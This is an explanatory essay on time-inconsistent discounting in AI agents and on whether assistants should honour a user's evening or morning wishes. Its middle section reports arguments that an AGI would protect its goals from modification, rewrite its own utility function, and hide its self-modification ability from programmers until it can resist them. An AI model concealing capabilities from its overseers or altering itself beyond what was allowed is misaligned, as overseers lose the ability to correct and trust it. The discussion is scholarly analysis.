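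Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player should choose the even policy, since it moves first and 2/3 is better than 1/2. But at step 2 the agent would rather switch to the odd policy, which would give it 3/4 at step 3. If every player picked its favourite equilibrium, the agent would go back to postponing for ever. Equilibrium planning therefore helps this agent only if its later selves accept the equilibrium that an earlier one chose. The agent also has to know exactly how its weights will change at every later step. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how players might choose an equilibrium surprisingly understudied, and they see it as another reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

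### Learning an equilibrium policy

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, developed a way for a reinforcement learner to find such policies in tasks with a fixed last step. Their method, backward policy iteration, starts with a policy and improves it one step at a time, from the last step to the first. At each step, it looks for the action that is best by that step's own standards, given what the agent will do afterwards.

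This learner has to adjust values as it passes them back from one step to the next, whereas an ordinary learner can use them directly. In the three-step example, the player at step 2 values taking the 3 at 9, but the player at step 1 values the same outcome at 5 because it uses its own weights. Lesmana and Pun prove that the process ends and that its result is an equilibrium. They also derive versions that learn from simulated experience, which they tested on an investment problem. That problem is inconsistent because the investor dislikes variance, so the test provides little evidence about discounting.

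Lesmana and Pun give two reasons for preferring an equilibrium to the resolute agent's approach of fixing the best plan at the start. Events may differ from what the agent expected, especially over a long period, and the best initial plan can be very hard to compute. Neither reason is strong where discounting is the only source of inconsistency. A policy already specifies what to do after every possible observation, so chance alone doesn't make it obsolete, although a wrong model of the environment might. The agent can also compute the best initial plan with the usual methods if it keeps the weights it first gave each date and uses a clock. Lesmana and Pun also point out that a plan is no use to an agent that can't make itself follow it, and this objection is harder to answer.

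### When it pays to bind a later self

To get a commitment, an agent should give up no more utility than the difference between the value of its best plan and the value it would get by planning around its later selves. In the three-step example, that is 9 − 8 = 1. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, a lock that makes the agent wait is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on Monday, though a naive agent would give up nothing for it.

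The commitment also has to hold on Tuesday, when the agent prefers taking the 16 to waiting, which it then values at 15. A contract that fines it slightly more than 1 for taking the 16 is therefore enough, and if the contract works, the agent never pays the fine. The table shows how the required fine changes with the size of the Tuesday reward.

| Reward on Tuesday | Value of the lock on Monday | Fine needed on Tuesday |
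|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 2.25 | More than 0.5 |
| 16 | 2 | More than 1 |
| 18 | 1 | More than 3 |
| 19.5 | 0.25 | More than 4.5 |

As the temptation grows, the agent needs a stronger lock but gains less from having one. When the temptation reaches 20, the agent no longer wants a lock, because even on Monday it doesn't mind taking the sooner reward.

A fine has an advantage over an unbreakable lock. If the agent learns on Tuesday that the reward of 30 will never arrive, it can take the 16, pay the fine and keep almost 15, whereas with the lock it would get nothing.

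Miller and Yampolskiy imagine that an AGI could use rougher methods, leaving its later self with fewer resources or less intelligence, or corrupting the information that reaches it. The later self would know what the earlier one wanted and that the earlier one had been better placed to decide, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a serious mistake. They note that these methods make bad decisions more likely, and that they fail if the later self could face more situations than the earlier one could leave instructions for.

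### Why agents protect their utility functions

An agent that can edit its own code might not need to restrict its future choices, because it could change its preferences instead. But Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, makes the well-known argument that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a book-loving agent that somehow acquires the goal of burning books. It would then work against everything it used to care about, so an agent that foresees this change will try to prevent it.

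He allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a particular value in it. The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Or the agent might benefit from acquiring a desire for revenge and letting its opponents know, since they would then be less likely to attack.

Omohundro also expects such systems to remove their own irrationalities, because others could exploit them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Competitors only create pressure to fix the weaknesses they have already found, but a machine that studies its own design could look for all of them.

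A hyperbolic discounter's preferences are not circular in this way on any one day, but a trader can still exploit it if it is naive. Suppose the agent owns a claim to the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it pays a fee of 1 to exchange this for the claim to 30 on Wednesday, which it values at 2 more. On Tuesday it pays 0.5 to change back. It ends up with the claim it started with and has lost 1.5 in fees. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second exchange and refuse the first, unless the first could not be reversed. The threat of exploitation therefore gives an agent a reason to predict its own behaviour, but an agent that does so may face little further risk from the trader.

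Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) gave a precise version of the argument for protecting one's goals in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its interface and uses it to give itself full marks whatever happens. An agent that judged the outcome by its original goal would see that this wins no games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent that judges the future by its current utility function and discounting will not choose to modify either.

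These arguments assume that an agent preserves its preferences by not modifying itself. This is true of the agents Everitt and colleagues consider, which have a constant discount factor, but not of an agent that restarts a hyperbolic discount curve at every step. The relative weights that agent gives to rewards at different dates shift even if it does nothing. Judged by its preferences on Monday, its unmodified Tuesday self has the wrong goals. It therefore has a reason to change its utility function, by the same reasoning that leads a consistent agent to protect its own.

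Miller and Yampolskiy extend Omohundro's exception for conflicts to inconsistent agents. They argue that an inconsistent AGI's later selves are in some sense other agents, so it may change its preferences to influence them. The comparison is a little loose. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström list three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function. It must expect to do better by its old function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of the function. An inconsistent agent needs only the first condition, because it changes its later self directly and doesn't have to influence how others treat it. Miller and colleagues also think that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent would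 probably leave its utility function alone. This doesn't follow for an inconsistent agent, because its later selves would be just as powerful as it is.

### The repaired weights

To stop itself from changing its mind, an inconsistent agent can make its later selves keep the weights it uses now. Suppose it currently gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). A date that is n periods away when the agent makes the change has a weight of 1/(1 + n). After m periods, the same date is only t = n − m periods away. Since n = t + m, the later self will give it the original weight if it uses

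1/(1 + t + m).

Miller and Yampolskiy propose this repair, where m is the number of periods since the agent changed its preferences. If the agent makes the change on Monday, its choice between the 16 and the 30 looks like this.

| | m | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 16/(1 + 1 + 0) = 8 | 30/(1 + 2 + 0) = 10 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 16/(1 + 0 + 1) = 8 | 30/(1 + 1 + 1) = 10 |

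The agent plans to wait and then waits. This is fixed-date discounting, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

The repaired agent still doesn't discount exponentially. When m periods have passed since the change, it gives a reward one period away (1 + m)/(2 + m) times the weight of an immediate one. This fraction is 1/2 at m = 0, 2/3 at m = 1 and 10/11 at m = 9, whereas for an exponential agent it would stay constant. The repaired agent therefore becomes more and more patient, exactly like the agent in an earlier section that updates on having survived. That agent becomes patient because it learns that the danger is low, but the repaired agent does so without learning anything, by carrying out a preference it had when it made the change.

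A quasi-hyperbolic agent, by contrast, applies its extra penalty β to every date after the day of the change. Once that day is over, the penalty applies equally to all remaining dates, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. From then on, the repaired agent behaves as an exponential discounter with a factor of δ.

The result depends on the day the agent makes the change. If it waits until Tuesday, m is 0 on Tuesday and the agent takes the 16. It will be consistent from then on, but it will have made Tuesday's preferences permanent instead of Monday's.

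Once the agent has changed its discount curve, it has no reason to change it back. On Tuesday, returning to the old curve would lead it to take the 16, which it values at 8, instead of the 30, which it values at 10. Omohundro's argument now applies to it in full. An agent that had used a lock instead would still want to open it on Tuesday.

Changes that an agent makes to win over other agents can be less stable. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that allies itself with a thumbtack maximizer by agreeing that both will value the two products equally. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its values, and they give in. The paperclip maximizer approved of each change by the utility function it had at the time, yet it ends up opposed to its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have included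 a rule against any later change that was worse by its original function. An agent that repairs only its discounting doesn't need such a rule against its own later selves, because they will agree with it about how to weight different dates. A threat from outside could still change its goals.

If an agent keeps its old weights and also cares about the past, it can end up valuing the past more than the present. At m = 9, the day of the change has a weight of 1, while the present has a weight of 1/10. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a forum post about controlling AI, describes the same effect in a consistent agent that discounts by 10% a year and sees a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible. After roughly 70 years, the agent's best option by its own standards would be to look for a way to travel back in time. The post suggests that designers should regularly reduce the weight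 the agent gives to the past. This would not make the agent's plans inconsistent, because the relative weights of future dates would stay the same.

### Accepting the later self's preferences

An inconsistent agent could also resolve the conflict by accepting its impatience. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski argued, years before Miller and Yampolskiy, that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one point in time and become more patient for the rest of its life. But abramdemski added that people find it hard to force patience on their later selves, and may instead come to accept that they will always discount steeply, as in the advice to "seize the day". Abramdemski suspects that people could settle on almost any discount rate, depending on their circumstances.

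Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational AGI would not resolve the inconsistency by adopting its later self's preferences. If it preferred those preferences to its own, they would already be its own, and there would be no inconsistency. That holds for a machine that judges everything by its current utility function. The post is about people, who may dislike being in conflict with themselves and give up either side to end it. A machine trained to avoid contradicting itself might do the same, and could become consistent by giving up the long-term plan.

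### Why an agent might leave itself alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not make the change, at least at first.

The simplest reason an agent might stay inconsistent is that it can't change its utility function. Its creators may have blocked such changes, perhaps because they believed they had got the function right. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold, since a sufficiently intelligent machine would treat them as problems to solve. But he is thinking of improvements that make a machine better at everything it does afterward. Repairing a slight inconsistency may bring only a small gain, according to Lattimore and Hutter's bound on regret, and a machine might not think that worth the effort of breaking through a barrier.

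The AGI might also dislike changing itself. Omohundro thinks a machine could get around this too, for example by building another machine to make the change. Miller and Yampolskiy compare the AGI to someone who is attracted to very charitable people but dislikes coming second to strangers, and who might live with the conflict because removing it would mean giving up something they value. The comparison doesn't fit the repair very well, because the repaired weights are identical to the old ones at m = 0, so the agent gives up none of its present goals. To resist the repair, it would have to object to the act of changing itself, or to what the change does to its later selves.

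An AGI that can easily bind its later selves has no need to change them if it faces a single known temptation, such as the 16 on Tuesday. But if it faces thousands of choices it can't foresee, it would need a separate commitment for each one, or one so broad that it also blocked sensible responses to new information. Repairing the weights instead would cover all of these choices at once.

Some of the reasons only justify a delay. An AGI that was still under human control might hide its ability to modify itself, so as not to alarm its programmers before it was strong enough to resist them. Miller and Yampolskiy don't mention that an agent with inconsistent preferences might fail to carry out this plan. It would have to hide for years in return for a distant reward, and its later selves might abandon the plan before then. An agent with more to gain from waiting therefore has more reason to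 make itself consistent early.

An agent might also put off making its preferences consistent because of the time it would take. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement. Because the universe is expanding, some resources move permanently out of the AGI's reach with every nanosecond it spends revising its preferences.

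A hyperbolic discounter might even put off making itself consistent. Suppose it loses 3 units of utility on the day it makes the change and 1 unit on each day before that. With weights of 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days, the discounted loss is 3 if it makes the change today and 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 if it makes it tomorrow. An agent that understood the daily loss but expected each day to act the next day would never make the change. If it correctly predicted its own future choices, it would delay at most seven days in any equilibrium, because waiting eight days would bring a discounted loss of about 3.05, more than the loss from acting at once.

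### Whose clock counts the periods?

Miller and Yampolskiy's last reason comes from physics. The repaired weights depend on m, the time since the change, but under relativity, less time passes for a fast traveller than for someone who stays at home.

Suppose an AGI makes its discounting time-consistent, then copies itself and sends the copy to another star and back at about 90% of the speed of light. When the copy returns, nine years have passed at home and four on the ship. The two began with identical preferences, but they now choose differently when offered 16 now or 18 in a year. For the original, a year's wait reduces a reward to 10/11 of its value, so it values the 18 at about 16.4 and waits. For the copy, the same wait reduces a reward to 5/6 of its value, so it values the 18 at 15 and takes the 16.

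Miller and Yampolskiy add that a later self only partly bound to an old plan could exploit this by travelling fast or staying near a black hole, which would change how much time had passed for it. The original agent would then have to plan for such tricks, or avoid them by defining m by a clock that stays at home, though a distant traveller might have trouble reading it. Exponential discounters would not need to agree on m, because their trade-off between now and next year never changes.

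Relativity is an unusual source of clock error, but an operator who restarts a machine and resets its clock would cause the same problem, as with the power discounting described earlier.

### What both sides assume about machines

A reader commenting on *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* expects rational self-modifying agents to quickly correct their discounting wherever it interferes with their goals. The reader compares them with investors, who often need only a little education to extend their time horizons by a factor of 10 to 100. But an agent with a longer horizon can still be inconsistent. The reader also regards discounting as a rule of thumb for dealing with uncertainty. If it is only that, the agent can replace it with a better forecast. But if the discount weights are part of what the agent wants, it has no reason to get rid of them and would at most stop them from shifting.

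Miller and Yampolskiy, like the reader, have in mind an agent that knows it is inconsistent. A naive agent, which doesn't know this, would have no motive to change. On Monday it expects to collect the 30 with or without the repair, so it values both futures at 10. *Model-based Utility Functions* assumes that an agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement, and a naive agent expects none. It would first have to notice that it keeps abandoning its plans.

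They also have in mind a machine that can find and rewrite its own utility function. Omohundro accepts that the first powerful systems may have goals buried in a complicated algorithm, but he expects them to work out what those goals are before changing anything else. Hyper-Rainbow, the Atari player from an earlier section, uses a discount formula that programmers wrote, and none of its actions can change that formula. Its behaviour changes as it learns, but Everitt and colleagues point out that ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because the agent is still following a single overall policy. In their own model, they deliberately exaggerate by letting an agent make any change to itself at any time.

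An agent based on a language model may be able to edit files, including notes or instructions that it will read later, but it has no discounting formula that it could look up and correct. As the previous section showed, some models don't have a stable preference about waiting. Writing a note such as "wait for the 30" is more like restricting a later choice than correcting the preference behind it, since the model stays the same and a later run can ignore the note.

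In 2019, Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model of an agent that could give something up to make its own preferences consistent. A simulation could test the idea without an AGI. The programmer would give a hyperbolic agent one extra action, which keeps its discount weights fixed from that moment on, and vary how much the agent must give up to take it. In the example of the 16 and the 30, a sophisticated agent should be willing to give up as much as 2 on Monday, while a naive agent should not be willing to give up anything.

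## Should a machine copy the inconsistency of the person it serves?

A user asks her assistant at night to wake her at six for a run. At six, she tells it to leave her alone. Suppose getting up has a utility of −6 for her at that moment, the run has a utility of 10 later in the day, and she halves the value of everything that isn't immediate (quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1). At night, she values getting up to run at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, because both utilities are in the future. In the morning, she values it at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she would rather stay in bed.

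Suppose a person asks her assistant at night to wake her early, then asks it in the morning to let her sleep. If she wakes with a fever, the assistant should let her sleep, because she has learned something she didn't know at night. The case is harder when the morning feels exactly as she expected. An assistant that always does what she currently wants will then copy her inconsistency, setting the alarm every night and cancelling it every morning.

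### Obeying the latest instruction

The case for obedience starts from the standard assumptions of welfare economics. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, list three: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, a single stable set of preferences lies behind her judgements, and she chooses according to those preferences. An assistant that accepts the first assumption has no grounds for telling her she is wrong to stay in bed. Obedience is also predictable, and a machine that ignores "stop" because it has a theory about what someone really wants could be dangerous in other situations. Strotz would have agreed that she has no reason to follow last night's plan to get up once that plan is no longer the best one.

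But she was also the best judge of her own well-being at ten the night before, when she asked for help because she expected to feel differently at six. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction can't carry out such a request. The first assumption doesn't determine which judgement to follow once the second has failed. Bernheim and Taubinsky also describe a more radical criticism, that on many matters people have no settled preferences until someone asks, and then construct an answer from whatever is most salient. If that is true of the run, neither her evening answer nor her morning one expresses a preference she already had.

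### Serving the long-run preferences

Behavioural economists who study quasi-hyperbolic discounting usually measure a person's welfare with β set to 1, which removes the extra penalty on delay. By that standard the run is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and the assistant should try to get her up. The best argument for this standard is that the user herself would favour the run if the assistant asked her a week before, at bedtime, or about any morning except the present one.

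However, it is easy for her to favour an early run at ten at night, because her later self will have to leave the warm bed. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, argue that even if inconsistent preferences were irrational, an outsider would not be justified in picking some of them as the person's "true" preferences. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses a similar criticism by the economist Robert Sugden, who objects to the idea of a rational agent hidden inside each person.

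An assistant can't easily avoid the dispute by asking what is good for her, because, as Bernheim and Taubinsky point out, philosophers disagree about that too. If well-being consists of pleasure, the assistant should estimate how she will feel over the whole day. If it consists of having certain goods in one's life, such as health, her opinion at either hour may not matter much. If it consists of getting what one prefers, the assistant still has to decide which hour's preference to follow.

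The long-run standard is also harder to apply to a hyperbolic discounter, because her discount weights include no separate penalty to remove. The assistant would have to decide how far away a choice must be before her view of it counts as her long-run view.

### What would a loyal adviser do?

Lawyers have a version of the same dispute. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or trustee, must by law act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. Benthall and Shekman explain that loyalty can mean following the person's instructions or using discretion to serve their best interests. They favour the second interpretation for AI systems, since nobody can write instructions that cover everything a complex system does. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by mistake.

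Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary, as an adviser, could help correct time-inconsistency, and they cite an argument that it may have a duty to do so. A machine might learn what someone values by assuming one level of patience, then advise her as if she were more patient. This is risky because a reward function inferred under one discount function can lead to the wrong advice under another, as Skalse and Abate showed.

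A fiduciary's duties also depend on its role, so it need only consider the person's interests within the context in which it serves her. A running coach could therefore advise her to get up at six to run while a sleep clinic advises her to stay in bed, and both would be loyal to her.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers the objection that a fiduciary assistant would override what users say they want. It replies that a fiduciary should guide people while respecting their autonomy, and should not act as a moral authority. In this case, the assistant might remind the user of what she said at night and then let her sleep. That largely answers the charge of paternalism, but the user loses much of the help she asked for, since she may well ignore a reminder.

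Some tests of language models already reward advice that favors the long term. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide for advice about choosing between immediate satisfaction and a clearly better long-term outcome. A response that clearly recommends the long-term option scores 0, the best mark. A response that enthusiastically recommends immediate satisfaction, with a justification such as "you deserve it", scores 100. Presenting both sides without a clear recommendation scores 50, which counts as partly misaligned.

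*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, and the AI's goal always matches the user's long-term goal. This design is reasonable where one option is clearly better and the user wants advice, but it doesn't show what an assistant should do when the user gives an order.

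### Holding her to a commitment

If a user says at night, "Wake me even if I tell you not to," the assistant doesn't have to work out what is in her interest, because she has told it which later instruction to ignore. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* similarly argues that paternalistic public policy can be compatible with liberal principles if reasonable people can voluntarily consent to a rule that allows it.

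Contracts can achieve something similar. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) show that, in their model, as contracts cover longer periods, the consumption of people biased towards the present approaches the path their long-run preferences favour, and the welfare loss from the bias eventually vanishes. These people can therefore get most of what is best by the long-run standard through agreements they choose to sign.

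The main objection is that the self who has to get up never agreed to the commitment. The evening request came first, but that is a weak reason to favor it. If the user said one morning, "Never wake me for a run again, whatever I tell you at night," that instruction would come before the next evening's request, but few people would think it should win for that reason. A better reason is that she is calmer at night, though she may be calm only because getting up is still hours away. The strongest reason is that she made the commitment knowing how the morning would feel, and she bears nearly all the consequences herself. The case is much weaker for a commitment she made five years ago, when she knew less about her present life.

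The assistant could also let her abandon the plan if she pays a fine, like the one in the previous section. A fine slightly above 1 would keep her to the plan on an ordinary morning, but she would pay it if she had a fever, so the assistant wouldn't have to judge whether she was ill.

### Letting her selves bargain

A fourth approach treats the user's present and future selves as two people who can make a deal. Rasmusen (2012) considers whether the self who gains from a decision could compensate the self who loses and still be better off. If so, the decision passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

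Suppose the assistant can offer her an indulgent breakfast that raises her utility by 3 immediately but lowers it by 3 later in the day. At six, getting up with the breakfast is worth 3 − 6 + 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 0.5, so she prefers it to staying in bed. At night, the same plan is worth 0.5 × (3 − 6 + 10 − 3) = 2, the same as the run alone. Both selves accept the deal, so nobody has to decide which one is the real one.

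Rasmusen warns that such a deal depends on whether the future self controls enough resources to compensate the present self, and on whether the present self will accept compensation that comes at the future self's expense. In this example, the assistant must also be able to withhold the breakfast unless she runs, because at six the breakfast without the run is worth 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to her, more than the deal.

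The terms also depend on who starts with the right to decide. If she is entitled to stay in bed, her later self has to give her the breakfast in exchange for the run. If she is obliged to run, her later self owes her nothing, and she would have to offer something in exchange for staying in bed. Treating the selves as separate people doesn't settle which starting point is fair. It may also leave out something important about the person as a whole. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* argues that theories of multiple selves can't account for concerns about autonomy.

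### Freezing or balancing the rewards

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, asks what a consistent version of an inconsistent person would want. His model gives the person two kinds of reward, a long-term one and a short-term one, and the short-term one fades faster with delay. For the runner, let these be fitness, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, and comfort, with a factor of 0.5. If R_L and R_S are the long-term and short-term rewards, then on day t she maximizes the sum, over every delay n from 0 upwards, of

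0.9^n · R_L(t + n) + 0.5^n · R_S(t + n).

She restarts this calculation every day, so comfort counts in full whenever it is immediate and hardly at all in her long-term plans.

Armstrong's first remedy is to freeze the weights, as in fixed-date discounting. This makes the user consistent, but comfort soon stops mattering. After ten days, its weight relative to fitness has fallen to (0.5/0.9)^10, or about 1/357, of its original value. An assistant acting on these weights would give up 350 units of comfort for one unit of fitness. The most patient member of a group gains control in the same way when the group keeps its original weights, but here one of the user's own sources of enjoyment loses influence.

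His second remedy is to give both rewards the same discount factor. This also makes her consistent, but with the opposite effect. Comfort then counts as much as fitness in plans for next month or next year, so her assistant might schedule years of lie-ins.

The third option is to design a new reward function that keeps roughly the mixture of behaviour the person typically shows. If she runs on three mornings out of five and regards sleeping in on the other two as a harmless quirk, the assistant could keep that proportion and move the lie-ins to rainy days. If she regards them as an indulgence, it could allow slightly fewer. This seems the most humane of the three options, but it treats her past behaviour as a guide to how she should live, so someone who wants to run daily but manages it once a month would get help running once a month.

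In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent designing a successor now will judge the design by its current utility function. An inconsistent agent might repair itself for the same reason, and in both cases the result depends on when the agent acts. If the user set up her assistant at six in the morning, freezing would make her long-term plans neglect comfort just as much, but it would also give that morning's lie-in its full weight. Her assistant is also different from a successor, because it will serve her later selves as well as the one who configured it. A choice that is rational for her on the day of setup may therefore be unfair to her over her lifetime.

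### A machine that she can overrule

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models a machine that plans around a person's inconsistency. At each step, the machine proposes an action, which the person either allows or overrides. Overriding carries a penalty, such as the effort of taking the wheel of a self-driving car. The simulated person overrides if they think another action is better than the machine's by more than this penalty. The person assumes that the machine will agree with them from the next step onwards.

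The test uses a version of Evans and colleagues' town, where someone heading for a vegetarian café gives in at a doughnut shop on the way. The machine drives the person to a vegan restaurant. It has to learn from the person's reactions how steeply they discount and how much they mind being overridden. For steep hyperbolic discounters, the outcome depends on how much they mind being overridden.

| Cost of overriding | What happens once the machine has learned |
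|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | They stop for a doughnut, because the person overrides the machine whenever they disagree |
| Between 0.21 and 0.4 | The machine takes a detour two steps longer, and the person allows it |
| Above 0.4 | The machine drives straight past the doughnut shop |

In the middle case, the machine first tries the direct route, and the person takes over at the doughnut shop. It then learns to leave that route earlier, while the doughnut is still far enough away that the person doesn't think the two extra steps are worth an override. For the runner, a similar detour might be a run after work, when she has no warm bed to leave.

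These results come from simulated people who behaved as the model assumes, so they don't show how real users would react. The researchers also scored each journey by its total undiscounted reward, which builds the long-run standard into the result. The last row of the table raises another concern, which is that a designer could follow Çelikok and colleagues' rule that the machine never prohibit an option and still get their way by making the override inconvenient. An alarm on the far side of the bedroom works like this if silencing it takes more than 1 unit of effort. The alarm is closer to coercion than commitment if the manufacturer, rather than the user, put it there.

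### When more engagement means less welfare

An assistant might avoid choosing between the user's selves by learning from what she does. If she dismisses the alarm every morning, it could wrongly conclude that she doesn't like running. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies this mistake in online platforms. It models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay.

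The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The user consumes items such as posts or videos, one after another. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking self while she is still interested, and she remains interested after each item with probability q. After any item, there is also a probability p that it hooks the impulsive self, who moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If each item takes up time worth 1 elsewhere, the expected results of a visit are

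session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The first term in the session length is the number of items the user wants to see. The second is the number she consumes after she has had enough, each of which lowers her utility by 1. If she expects a visit to leave her worse off, the forward-looking self keeps her from visiting.

Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each.

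| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if she visited | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, users' utility falls until they suddenly quit. Before they quit, their sessions grow from 10 items to 15, so the platform assumes they are happier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness can vary, the content that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

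Longer sessions can be good for her. If the platform instead made its content interesting for longer, so that her session had 13 items and she wanted all of them, her utility would rise to 6.5. Session length alone can't distinguish this case from the row with three unwanted items. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, with v equal to 1.5 + 0.4p, her utility rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where engagement peaks.

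More generally, if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

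Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out which situation they are in. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish. A platform could also ask users how long they want to spend and compare the answers with how long they stay. It shouldn't simply minimize the difference, since a user who never visits has no unwanted time.

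Kleinberg and colleagues state openly that their model includes only the forward-looking self's utility. If it also included the impulsive self's enjoyment, some of the unwanted items might be worth the time. The model therefore explains how a well-meaning platform could fail by the forward-looking self's standard, but it gives no reason to prefer that standard.

Benthall and Shekman think the law could require more care. They imagine a court judging a social media company by what a prudent user would want, informed by research on addiction and well-being. Under that standard, treating engagement as a measure of users' best interests would be negligent even if the company acted in good faith.

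### Which moment should count?

Work from 2025 and 2026 often asks this question without settling it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI companion should satisfy its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow people's latest moral preferences, their earlier ones or some combination. Some participants in that study considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have stopped paying attention to all the information or worked out what mattered to them. The AI should clearly follow the change only if they had worked out what mattered.

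The runner's assistant can more easily tell a change of mind from a temporary reversal, because it can ask her again at night. If she still wants to run tomorrow, the morning's refusal was probably a reversal. If she no longer wants to run at all, it should stop waking her.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and point out that it is unclear which layer should have authority. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only within limits. One limit caps how much conflict builds up between the layers. Another, called reflective endorsement, caps how far the person would reject the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end.

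Both limits leave room for abuse. An assistant could reduce the runner's inner conflict by persuading her to give up running, and it could earn her approval at the end by gradually changing what she approves of. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that nobody has tested on users, and they don't explain why the last self should be the judge rather than the first.

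They also summarize work by Carroll and colleagues, who found that existing training methods already favour particular moments. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences that people reveal in demonstrations, training on human feedback favours later evaluations, and recommendation systems favour immediate engagement. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule under which a machine acts only if each of the person's changing reward functions rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Under that rule, the runner's morning preference would block the alarm every day. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes the test.

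*ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that a personal agent can fail its user by intervening too little as well as too much. It calls for research on agents whose initiative users can adjust and whose actions they can reverse. For the runner, that could mean an alarm and one reminder by default, with a penalty for going back to bed only if she asked for one the night before. If the assistant wrongly lets her sleep, she can run tomorrow. It would have more reason to insist on a delay if she asked it at six in the morning to empty her pension account, because that would be harder to undo.
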